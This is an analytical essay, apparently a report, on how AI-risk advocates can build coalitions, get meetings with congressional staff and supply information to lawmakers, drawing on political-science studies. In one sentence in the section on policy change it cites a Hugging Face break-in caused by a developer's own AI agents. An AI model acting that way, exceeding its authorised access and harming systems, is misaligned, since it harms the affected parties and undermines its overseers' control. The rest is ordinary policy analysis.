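AI risk meets some of these conditions. Developers and outside researchers can run controlled experiments on models, so opponents might come to agree on whether a particular safeguard works. They are much less likely to agree on whether slowing down would put the United States at too great a disadvantage, because that depends on how companies and foreign governments would respond. An advocate arranging a meeting between the two sides would probably do better to put the safeguard on the agenda.

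Even when neither side changes its position, evidence can influence a policy broker, someone whose main concern is to keep conflict within limits and find a reasonable solution. A broker might be a committee chair, a civil servant or a respected scientist. Advocates may achieve more by briefing a broker than by winning a public debate with a committed opponent.

The evidence for this is patchy. Studies suggest that learning within a coalition mostly reinforces what its members already think, and the results on learning between opponents are mixed. In Danish pharmacy policy, Larsen and co-authors found that opponents had learned from each other about secondary matters, as expected, but also about policy core beliefs, which, under the theory, should hardly change.

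### How policy changes

Sabatier originally thought that major change needed a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government. The 1979 revolution in Iran, for example, affected US policy on car pollution through its effects on the oil supply and Ronald Reagan's election. A shock can shift money and public support from one coalition to another, or open a new venue.

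In 2007 Sabatier added shocks from inside the subsystem, such as the oil spill off Santa Barbara, California. An internal shock also casts doubt on the beliefs of the coalition whose policies failed. The Hugging Face break-in was internal because a leading developer's own agents caused it. A war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips would be external and would not obviously discredit either side's views on safety.

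Policy can also change because members of the dominant coalition learn something, or because rival coalitions negotiate. The most important condition for negotiation is a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find existing policy unacceptable and neither has a better place to pursue its goals. Talks also need a neutral chair, funding from both sides, representatives of all the main parties, and the same people attending for perhaps a year. A developer that is content with light federal rules has little reason to negotiate. Fifty conflicting state laws might give it one, so advocates who want a federal deal have a reason to keep working in the states.

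Finally, a higher level of government can impose a change, as Congress does when it overrides state law.

Researchers have applied the framework enough times to count how often these pathways appear. *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications, and *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed another 161 from 2007 to 2014. *Policy Change* (2017) examined the 148 policy processes covered by 67 articles from the later period. The counts below cover the 131 cases in which policy changed, and come from Knowt's study notes on that review, also titled *Policy Change*.

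| Pathway | Policy changes | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| External shock | 78 | 60% |
| Learning | 73 | 56% |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 31% |
| Imposed by a higher level of government | 20 | 15% |
| Internal shock | 13 | 10% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 71 of the changes involved more than one pathway. An internal shock was the sole pathway in only one case, which is a reason to doubt that an AI accident would produce a law by itself. The most common accompanying factor was mobilisation by the weaker coalition, which occurred in 81 cases.

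An advocate cannot work out from these figures how likely a shock is to change policy. Only 17 of the 148 processes ended without change, because researchers prefer to study cases in which something happened. Suppose that 20 out of 200 decades of policymaking brought a major change, and that a shock preceded 12 of those 20 changes (60%, as in the table). If shocks also occurred in 108 of the 180 decades without a major change (again 60%), major change would be equally likely with or without a shock.

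The review's evidence that shocks produce major changes while learning produces minor ones is also weaker than it seems. External shocks were present in 64% of major changes and 60% of all changes. Learning was present in 60% of minor changes and 56% of all changes. With only 28 major and 20 minor changes, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results on the stability of coalitions. The framework predicts that the line-up of allies and opponents on major controversies stays much the same for a decade or so. Some studies found this, while others found that members defected.

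### Dowding's objection

Dowding (2018), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that the framework is largely descriptive, that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial, and that few of them have much evidence behind them. Dowding tests a hypothesis by asking whether its opposite is believable. For example, the framework claims that people give up secondary beliefs, such as views on budget lines, before they admit weaknesses in their policy core. Hardly anyone expects the reverse, so confirming the claim teaches us little.

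The revised hypothesis about major change has a similar problem. The hypothesis is that such change requires an external shock, an internal shock, learning, a negotiated agreement or some combination of them, but almost any subsystem will experience at least one of these over ten years. Eight of the 131 changes apparently involved none of them, but a defender of the hypothesis could blame incomplete case studies.

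I think the objection is right about these hypotheses but not about all of them.

The prediction that opponents learn most at a moderate level of conflict passes Dowding's test, since one could reasonably expect them to learn most when relations are calm. So does the prediction that leaders of cause-based groups have less freedom to compromise than leaders of groups with a material interest. The Danish result also counts against triviality, because evidence could not contradict a trivially true hypothesis. But the hypotheses that could turn out to be wrong are also the ones with thin or mixed support, which is the other half of Dowding's complaint.

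A better defence is to make the vague hypotheses more exact. Sabatier had argued that a policy will not change significantly while the coalition defending it remains "in power", a phrase vague enough to fit most outcomes. Heinmiller's *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023) proposes a stricter version based on veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to a change. In this version, the defending coalition blocks major change if it controls even one veto player. Researchers and advocates can check whether it does before they know the outcome.

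Critics also complain that the framework keeps changing. Sabatier answers that researchers should revise a theory when evidence proves it wrong. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) continue the revisions in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a collection with eleven case studies. The framework is a poor forecasting tool, and is probably most useful to a campaign as a set of questions about who believes what and who can block a change.

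### Why groups join lobbying coalitions

An advocacy coalition can last for decades without a name or a formal organisation. A lobbying coalition is usually formed more deliberately, for a particular campaign, and researchers define it in different ways. Of 80 journal articles on the subject published between 1985 and 2023, 59 defined a coalition as groups that coordinate their behaviour, 12 as everyone on the same side of an issue, and six as groups with a formal organisation. Most of the articles were about the United States or Europe.

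Sixteen of these articles tested 77 hypotheses about why groups join coalitions. Groups were more likely to join on prominent and contested issues, when they already favoured sharing resources, and when a third party brought possible allies together. Weaker groups usually relied on coalitions more than strong ones, though a sizeable minority of studies found the opposite. One explanation is that a group needs a minimum of staff or expertise before others want it as a partner. A new AI charity may therefore need to become useful at something, such as reading draft bills quickly, before it looks for allies.

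Roughly three-quarters of the hypotheses about individual groups and about issues were supported. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true rate is probably lower.

These findings help explain why some researchers find that groups in coalitions win more often and others find that they win less often. If groups join forces mainly when a fight is hard, the selection problem will give coalitions a poor record even if each one improves its members' chances.

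### Do large or mixed coalitions change policy?

The best evidence comes from US agencies, which publish the comments they receive on draft rules. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced rules when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through White House review and argue that lobbying at that stage can have an effect, especially when groups agree.

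*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different types of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business interests. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, as did coalitions working on rules that attracted little attention. A related study of groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, summarised by Poliscidata, found that a coalition's diversity and money predicted influence, but that joining a coalition did not by itself.

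For legislation, the value of a mixed coalition seems to depend on how much publicity the issue gets. Junk (2019) argues in *When Diversity Works* that an alliance of businesses and charities can show policymakers that different interests agree, but that it takes more work than an alliance of similar groups and puts members' reputations at risk. According to Poliscidata's *Does Coalition Diversity Always Increase Policy Influence?*, the study covered 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. This makes sense if politicians need visible support to defend a prominent decision but mainly want expertise for an obscure one.

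The value of the signal depends on how independent the members are. Suppose a legislator thinks that any given group would endorse a good bill 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the bill is good. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by

$$2^5 = 32,$$

which takes an undecided legislator from 50% to 97%. If the five groups share a funder and always take the same position, their endorsements together still only double the odds, and the legislator reaches 67%. Ten AI safety organisations with the same few donors may add less to a letter than one teachers' union.

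### Breadth against dilution

Each new partner may want to change the demand. Suppose a group wants a law that lets independent testers delay a dangerous model. It values the law at 10 points and thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, for an expected value of 0.5. To bring in some developers, the group gives up the power to delay, which lowers the law's value to 4 points but raises its chance to 20%, for an expected value of 0.8. If the coalition expands until it can agree only on voluntary guidelines, worth half a point with a 60% chance, the expected value falls to 0.3. On these made-up numbers, the law without the power to delay is the best option.

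The result depends heavily on the value given to the weaker law. If testing without a power to delay would prevent almost no disasters, that law might deserve 1 point instead of 4, and the group should hold out. The group should also ask whether a weak law would build the expertise for a stronger one or let legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem, since it can't safely assume either.

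Partners also share the benefits and burdens of a coalition unequally, a point *Co-operation as currency* makes about groups that bring different resources. A small charity could write half the briefings while a company decides which amendments to accept. However, Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its bipartisan membership as a sign that it will win.

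Groups can work together without a joint platform. Sabatier distinguishes strong coordination, in which allies make and carry out a common plan, from weak coordination, in which they watch each other and adjust. For example, two organisations can support the same clause in separate letters without endorsing the rest of each other's demands. Separate letters signal agreement less strongly than a joint platform, but neither organisation has to change what it asks for.

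### The main groups in US frontier AI policy

The table sorts the main groups by their policy core beliefs about what the problem is and who should have authority over it. Organisations within each row differ, sometimes sharply.

| Group | What it sees as the main problem | Who it thinks should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk groups, such as the Center for AI Safety | Loss of control over AI, or its use to kill many people | Government or independent testers, before release |
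| Civil-rights and accountability groups, such as the AI Now Institute | Discrimination, surveillance and corporate power | Public agencies, courts and the people affected |
| Child-safety groups, such as Common Sense Media | Harm to children from chatbots and other products | Legislators and courts, through duties on companies |
| Unions, such as the AFL-CIO | Job losses and monitoring at work | Workers, through bargaining and labour law |
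| National-security hawks | China overtaking the United States | Federal security and export officials |
| Developers | Conflicting or costly rules; for some, also catastrophe | Mostly companies, under federal standards |
| Investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz | Rules that slow new companies | Markets, with laws against harmful uses |

Advocates can easily mistake similar positions for cooperation. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had language models play organisations affected by AI policy. In a simulation of a federal research programme, the agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, but the real companies had contributed separately. The agents were also suggestible. In another test, they adopted an action 35.5% of the time after a partner's persuasive pitch and 40.5% of the time when the researchers merely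 listed it as an option. Asking organisations whom they work with, as Weible did in California, takes longer but is more reliable.

### Which alliances rest on shared beliefs

Catastrophic-risk and accountability groups both believe that companies should not be left to check their own products. This shared belief could support years of joint work on outside audits, whistleblower protection and legal liability. But the groups disagree about which harms matter most. When an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it diverted attention from harms already happening. A joint campaign also risks losing Republican votes if it adds rules on discrimination. The alliance looks most promising where a single clause, such as a right for outside researchers to inspect models, serves both groups'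 goals.

Risk groups and some developers agree on how serious the problem is but often disagree about who should have authority. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, yet OpenAI opposed California's main safety bill the following year. A developer's support is valuable because it shows legislators that a company can operate under a rule, and because the company knows what is technically feasible. But the bill may be weakened until it requires only what the company already does. Risk groups should probably treat developers as partners on particular clauses and keep them out of decisions about the overall demand.

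Advocates on AI risk and national-security hawks agree mostly on particular measures, such as limits on chip exports and protection against the theft of models. Working with hawks can give advocates access to officials and committees that take little notice of charities. But many hawks want these measures so that the United States can build powerful AI faster, and they would be unlikely allies for a pause or a treaty with China.

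Economic interests also divide technology companies on this issue. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a proposal to make chipmakers serve US customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed it, while Microsoft, which buys them, supported it. Microsoft's support for this proposal was not evidence that it would favour other restrictions.

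Unions can bring members, money and long relationships with legislators, especially Democrats in state capitals. They share the accountability groups' concern about employers' power, which gives the two a shared belief to build an alliance on. They have less in common with catastrophic-risk groups, though both might support a bill that protects employees who report dangers. Unions can also seek limits on AI through bargaining. Hollywood's writers won such limits in 2023 through a strike and a contract, without a new law. A union that can get what it wants this way may leave a legislative campaign early.

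Investors who oppose controls on AI development are the least likely allies for risk groups. The two might jointly support funding for government research or better security testing, and an endorsement from such an unlikely partner would get attention. Weakening a core demand to win these investors over would be a mistake, because the two sides disagree about whether government should control development at all. Investors and developers have a firmer alliance against strict rules, though it can break when a rule costs start-ups more than large companies.

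Child-safety groups have wide public sympathy and support in both parties. They and catastrophic-risk groups usually agree on only one bill, such as a liability law that covers both a chatbot that harms a teenager and a model that helps an attacker. Such an alliance came together in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, unions, civil-rights groups, AI safety groups and many Republican state officials objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

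Shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year version with exemptions for some laws protecting children and artists, and then backed out. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt child-safety protections. An exemption like this gives child-safety groups most of what they need and removes their main reason to defend other AI laws. Risk groups could ask their partners to promise in advance not to accept a separate deal, though an organisation that could protect children sooner by accepting one has good reason not to make that promise.

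## Getting a hearing

Even a group with strong allies needs someone in a legislator's office to agree to meet, and that person is rarely the legislator. In the late 1970s, a House commission found that the average representative spent 1.1% of the working week with interest groups. In a 60-hour week, that would be about 40 minutes for all groups combined. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* (Liu 2022) uses the commission's figure to show how scarce access is.

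### Who grants a meeting

In a US congressional office, a request for the member's time normally goes to a scheduler. The scheduler keeps the member's calendar and recommends which invitations to accept, but doesn't usually work on policy. A request full of technical detail may therefore fail before anyone who could understand it reads it.

The chief of staff is the member's most senior aide. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), which draws on job advertisements, describes the role as advising on strategy, running the office and dealing with party leaders and committees. A chief of staff who likes a proposal can get others in the office to work on it. The legislative director runs the policy team and, according to the University of Virginia's *Description of the Field*, keeps in close contact with lobbyists.

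Legislative assistants each cover several subjects. They read proposals, meet the groups behind them and advise the member. An assistant who covers technology is therefore often the most useful person for an AI group to meet, though assistants can't commit the member to anything. The district director runs the local offices, and caseworkers help residents with problems such as a delayed visa. They rarely handle policy, but they can pass a concern to Washington.

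These titles are only a rough guide, because staff with the same title can do very different work (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Staff*, 2012). Committees have their own staff, who work for the chair or the senior member of the other party and write much of the text of bills. If a bill is stuck in committee, they may matter more than anyone in a member's personal office.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025, estimated how little attention a proposal can expect. Suppose an assistant works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. The time available for each proposal is

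$$\frac{3000}{6 \times 20 \times 25} = 1 \text{ hour a year}.$$

The Center thought 20 or 30 minutes per proposal would be more realistic after interruptions. Assistants ignore most proposals and spend days on a few, so hardly any proposal gets close to the average time. Still, the average explains why advocates usually have to use the first meeting to persuade the assistant that the subject deserves a second one.

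Members of the British Parliament have smaller staffs than members of Congress and are more likely to meet advocates themselves. But the government introduces most of the bills that become law, so winning over a backbencher (a member who holds no government or senior opposition post) usually does less to change policy than winning over a committee chair in Washington.

### Donors and constituents ask for the same meeting

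The best evidence on who gets meetings with members of Congress comes from a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked for meetings with 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored it.

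In each district, the group found around a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. It then emailed the office's scheduler to ask for 30 minutes with the representative or, failing that, a senior aide. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices from sets of similar ones, and the emails to those offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors". The emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical, and the visitors were donors in both groups.

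The email didn't say who they had donated to. If an office didn't answer within three working days, CREDO sent only one reminder. Before looking at any results, the researchers ranked officials by seniority. The table shows how often an office offered an official of at least the given rank.

| Rank offered | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
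| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label mostly affected whom the visitors met. It made a senior official more than three times as likely to attend, while the difference in getting any meeting was small enough to be chance. (The article's text gives 56.7% and 51.6% for any meeting, but its table shows that these are the shares of offices that granted none.)

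Eight of the 64 "donor" offices offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 "constituent" offices. Because offices were assigned at random, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the donor label had no effect. But the percentages are based on so few offices that "three to four times as often" is a loose estimate. The evidence is weaker for meetings with the member, leaving out those with the chief of staff ($p = 0.07$).

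The experiment also can't show why the label worked. Offices may have hoped for money or feared that it would go to an opponent. They may also have assumed that donors knew more about policy, or that the group cared more about this bill. A group without donors is at a disadvantage in each case, but what it can do about that depends on the reason. A charity can't compete if offices want money, but if they treat donations as a sign of seriousness, it may be able to show seriousness in another way.

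Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and several of them came from offices that had never answered the email. The experiment therefore shows an effect on access and none on influence. It was also far too small to rule out an effect on influence. Suppose a meeting with a senior official raised the chance of cosponsorship by 20 percentage points, which would be a great deal. The donor label raised the chance of such a meeting by about 13 points, so it would have produced

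$$64 \times 0.133 \times 0.20 \approx 1.7$$

extra cosponsors. No one could have told that apart from chance.

Other evidence on donors is mixed. Liu studied lobbyists for foreign clients, whom US law requires to report both their contacts with officials and their donations. From 1998 to 2019, they sought access almost only to legislators they had given money to. Donors were more likely to get it, but only from like-minded legislators of the same party. The donations were not randomly assigned, so the pattern could reflect existing friendships. When researchers sent public-records requests to US municipalities, they did not find an advantage for people who said they were donors. That result may not apply to meetings, because the law requires cities to answer records requests but a chief of staff can decline to meet.

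### What clients pay lobbyists for

Many companies get their meetings by hiring people who used to work in Congress. Between 1998 and 2008, people with federal government experience brought in about 56% of the revenue of US lobbying firms. They might earn this because they know the right people, or because they understand policy and procedure better than others do. To separate these explanations, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) examines what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. When a senator retires, a lobbyist who used to work for them loses that connection but still knows as much about health policy as before.

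The study compared lobbyists whose former bosses left Congress with lobbyists whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, stayed. When a senator left, a lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer. Revenue had not been falling before the departure, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss was between 31% and 36% when the senator had sat on the Finance or Appropriations committee. The average loss after a House member left was too small to distinguish from zero, though lobbyists tied to members of the powerful Ways and Means Committee lost about 35%.

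This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections. But the lobbyists kept roughly three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, which could reflect expertise, other contacts or both. Other contacts probably explain a good deal of it. *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018) finds that ties to former co-workers are the main reason ex-staffers are worth more as lobbyists. An advocate who knows a dozen Senate staffers but has never met a senator may therefore be better connected than they appear.

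Clients' willingness to pay doesn't prove that they get the policy they want. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what clients gain.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found value in both lobbyists' connections and their expertise. It counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on one issue. When legislators moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to change issues with them. For example, a lobbyist who had worked on health care might take up defence because a connected legislator had. This suggests that clients were not paying mainly for knowledge of an issue.

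Clients also paid more for connections than for expertise, according to the reports lobbying firms file on each client. Having a lobbyist with a relevant connection on the team added 8% to 10% to the price, while having a relevant specialist added 3% to 5%. When an issue became busier, more generalists took it up, and specialists didn't earn more.

Price reflects scarcity as well as usefulness, though, and far fewer people can ring the chair of the Finance Committee than can learn the details of a bill. Politicians also seemed to value expertise enough to listen to people from the other party. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want information from people who don't share their biases. The measure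 relies on donations, so it misses experts at charities that can't give money. The finding still offers some encouragement to AI researchers who want to talk to both parties.

### Getting in without donors or former staffers

The CREDO experiment is more encouraging for ordinary constituents than its headline finding suggests. After one or two emails, 43% of offices offered them a meeting, and 31% offered one with a legislative assistant, a district director or someone more senior. A small AI group couldn't find a dozen willing people in each of 191 districts, but it could in the districts of the few committee members whose votes it needs.

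Persistence probably helps too. CREDO avoided phone calls and visits because they would have made the experiment harder to control, but Kalla and Broockman expect that they would have won more meetings. Treating junior staff well also makes sense. The Congressional Research Service reports that career ladders in Congress are short and that staff can gain substantial responsibility quickly. An assistant who gets a clear answer about AI testing this year may be a legislative director in a few years.

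The revenue studies give advocates a reason not to rely on a single contact. A lobbyist who depends on one senator loses a lot when that senator retires, and a charity that depends on one enthusiastic aide has the same problem when the aide changes jobs. Getting to know several people in both parties and on the relevant committee takes more time but is much safer.

Technical help can get a group a hearing when an office has an urgent question. In the 2025 fight over state AI laws, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, analysed the five-year compromise that Senator Blackburn had agreed to. It concluded that the exemptions might not protect children's safety laws as she expected. Some advocates credit this analysis with helping to change her mind. Child-safety groups were pressing her at the same time, so nobody can say how much the analysis mattered, but it reached people who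 needed it within days, and even a better report would have been too late a month later. Getting a hearing doesn't guarantee influence, and the experiments by Camp and co-authors on lobbyists' expertise give reason not to assume that such help changes what lawmakers do.

### Fellows inside congressional offices

Some experts gain access to members of Congress by joining their staff. Fellowship programmes pay scientists and engineers to do this, usually for about a year. In aquatic science, where these programmes are well established, ASLO's *Careers in Public Policy* explains that a fellow covers fewer issues than a regular staffer and gives the office a specialist it could rarely afford. Many fellows stay on in Congress or move to agencies and charities.

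TechCongress does the same for technologists, and in 2026 it placed equal numbers of them with Democrats and Republicans. Its fellows write memos, do research and prepare members for hearings. An outside group might wait months to meet a senior staffer, such as a legislative director, but the fellows report directly to one, according to the job notice from TechCongress (2026).

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics objected that private money was shaping the advice that lawmakers received. They feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative disasters. They also pointed to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that might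 benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Two months later, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft had helped to fund another group of AI fellows, so the concern about private money did not apply only to funders focused on catastrophic risk.

Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that offices chose and directed their fellows. Supporters of such programmes add that Congress has very few technical staff, and that an office without a fellow may rely on company lobbyists instead.

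The reply answers the charge that funders give orders well, but it is weaker on selection. A programme that recruits mostly from people already worried about catastrophe can change the advice an office gets without telling fellows what to say. Insiders may also be valuable to the organisations they came from, since a lobbying firm's revenue tends to rise by about a third after one of its lobbyists takes a government job. Fellows are not lobbyists, and the host office can ignore their advice. But programmes would be easier to defend if they published their funders and selection criteria, and kept fellows away from decisions that directly affect a funder's finances.

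### What AI advocates report about their own meetings

The Center for AI Policy had few of the advantages that help companies get a hearing. For about two years it asked Congress to license the most dangerous AI systems, and it also backed smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. Its staff counted 406 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. It also held a demonstration day where researchers showed staffers and Representative Bill Foster some of the ways AI could go wrong.

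The Center publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. In three cases, offices accepted its changes to draft bills, one of which gave a safety office wider powers. That is about one case for every 135 meetings, but the ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because many of the meetings were introductions that might have led to results later. Congress did not adopt the licensing system.

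There are also hints that the Center influenced what members said. It endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later questioned AI chief executives about their security promises in words similar to those in the Center's questionnaire for candidates. Similar wording is better evidence of influence than a meeting, because it links something specific the group supplied to something the official did. But the Center and Kean could both have taken the wording from the same public debate.

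The Center closed because it ran out of money. One former employee blamed hiring too fast, which left people in jobs that didn't suit them, and disagreements over strategy, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. They also blamed donors, who preferred research to advocacy and set a very high bar for funding advocacy. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't easily judge how much each mattered. The closure is little evidence of whether the meetings were working, because donors had no good way to measure that. It did waste some of the relationships the meetings had built with staff, since these fade when nobody keeps them up.

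PauseAI US, which wants a treaty against building superhuman AI, reports more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. It relies heavily on local volunteers, so volunteers can apparently get meetings too.

Between late 2024 and May 2025, ControlAI, a campaign group in London, briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 members had supported it, but the government still hadn't introduced the AI bill it had promised.

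A public signature is a firmer result than a friendly conversation, because journalists can verify it and voters can ask about it later. But signing is much easier for a politician than proposing an amendment or voting against their party. Some of the signatories may have held these views already, and politicians who agree to a briefing on AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so the signatures can't show how many resulted from the briefings. They do show that the position has become respectable enough for a sizeable group to hold in public.

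All these accounts come from organisations that need to impress donors, and groups that got nowhere seldom publish a tally. Most also leave out how many requests they made, so readers can't tell whether 70 briefings came from 100 requests, which would suggest that politicians are eager to hear about AI, or from 3,000, which would suggest the opposite. A more useful record would list every request, including refusals, with the rank of the person who attended and anything the office later asked for. An unprompted call from a legislative assistant who wants help with a clause is better evidence of a group's standing than another dozen introductory meetings.

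## Supplying lawmakers with information and labour

A lawmaker's assistant who calls a group for help with a clause is usually short of time, and Hall and Deardorff based their theory of lobbying on that shortage. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, a pattern researchers had noticed since the 1960s. The pattern looks like wasted effort if lobbyists are trying to change minds, and vote buying doesn't explain it well either. The donations involved are also oddly small. One study of two farm bills estimated that farm groups had won votes by raising their donations by only $180 and $130.

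### How donated work stretches an office's time

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator has several goals and too few staff to pursue them all. Voting takes minutes, but writing an amendment or winning over colleagues takes many hours, so working on AI leaves an office less time for other issues, such as crop prices. Lobbyists work on one subject all year, so they can quickly do what would take a generalist assistant days.

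Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends $a$ of them on AI safety and $o$ on everything else. Its choices lie on the line

$$a + o = 100,$$

which economists call a budget line. A keen ally spends 40 hours on AI safety and a lukewarm ally spends 10. A group now gives each office ten hours of finished work, such as a background memo that staff would otherwise have written. Both offices can now reach any point on $a + o = 110$. If they divide their time in the same proportions as before, as Hall and Deardorff assume, the keen ally ends up with 44 hours of work on AI safety and the lukewarm ally with 11.

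Ten donated hours therefore add four hours of work on AI safety in one office and one hour in the other, because staff use most of the saved time for other things. An opponent could use it to fight the proposal, and an uncommitted legislator would probably not read the memo. So Hall and Deardorff predict that groups will help allies, avoid opponents and seldom approach uncommitted legislators.

Much of the help that lobbyists offer is useful only if staff put in time of their own. If a lobbyist suggests an amendment, for example, someone in the office has to work out the details and find supporters. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. Suppose the group gives the keen ally 15 minutes of help for every hour the office spends on AI safety. If staff still spend 40 hours on the issue, the group adds ten, for a total of 50. All ten donated hours now go to AI safety, compared with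 four when the group handed over a memo.

Hall and Deardorff also predict that groups will help their keenest allies most. Their algebra supports this for finished work, but less clearly for help that needs staff time. If a staff hour produces the same progress on any issue, their appendix implies that each hour of matched help, in small amounts, adds

$$s + \sigma(1-s)$$

hours of progress. Here $s$ is the share of its time the office already spends on the issue, and $\sigma$ measures how readily it switches to work that has become easier. When $\sigma = 1$, every ally gives the same return. When $\sigma = 2$, the lukewarm ally gives 1.9 hours and the keen one 1.6. The advice to avoid opponents is therefore firmer than the advice to concentrate on the most enthusiastic friend.

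The value of help also depends on what an office can do with its time. If an hour of staff work in a committee chair's office moves a bill three times as far as an hour in an ordinary member's office, the same help is worth three times as much in the chair's office.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds. They expect this when a legislator has no strong view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. These conditions mostly occur in the days before a major committee or floor vote. Even then, a group can tell an allied legislator which colleagues are wavering and let the ally persuade them.

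The theory implies that people whose groups can't afford lobbyists get less of their legislator's attention, even though the legislator has done nothing improper. When a legislator's assistant drops other work to use a lobbyist's help, something far down the office's list doesn't get done, and probably nobody notices. This happens whether the lobbyist works for a company or for an AI safety group with rich donors.

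### When a message is worth believing

Allies can usually take each other's word because they want the same thing. An official who doubts a group's motives needs another reason to believe it. De Figueiredo and Cameron (2019), in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, trace one such reason, which economists call a costly signal, to models by Potters and van Winden in 1992 and Austen-Smith in 1995. In these models, a message convinces the official because it would not have been worth sending if the claim were false.

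Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model could help people make biological weapons, and will delay its release only if that estimate rises to at least 50%. A safety group knows whether the claim is true. The group gains 5 from a delay if the claim is true and 2 if it is false, because it favours caution even when a delay is unnecessary. The table shows what the group would gain, after paying for its message, if the official acted on the message.

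| Cost of the message | Net gain if the claim is true | Net gain if the claim is false | What the official can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Nothing, since the group would send it either way |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | The claim is true |
| 6 | −1 | −4 | Nothing, since the group would never send it |

If the message is free, the official still sees only a 30% chance that the group's claim is true, so there is no delay. If the message costs the group 3, receiving it makes the official certain that the claim is true. The official can also learn from silence, because a group with a true claim would have paid to send the message.

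A message costing 1 is partly convincing. The two sides settle into a pattern in which the group sends the message in about 43% of the cases where its claim is false. That is just often enough that an official who receives the message thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and the official then acts on it half the time.

The signal works only if the group gains more from action when its claim is true. A group that gained 5 either way could not convince the official, however much it spent. This is a problem for an organisation whose income and reputation would grow after any new AI law, whether or not the law was needed.

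A group can show that it believes its claims by commissioning an expensive test whose result it can't control, or by risking its reputation on a claim that others will soon be able to check. It must never pay the official. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. Someone who privately thought the risks were small would have been unlikely to do the same. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he was saying, but weaker evidence that he was right. The model assumes that the group knows the truth, and nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is.

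De Figueiredo and Cameron test a version in which the official decides how strict a policy should be. Let $\theta$ be the strictness that the facts justify, $\theta_{\min}$ its lowest possible value, and $\delta$ how much stricter than the official the group would like the policy to be. To convince the official, the group has to spend

$$2\delta(\theta - \theta_{\min}).$$

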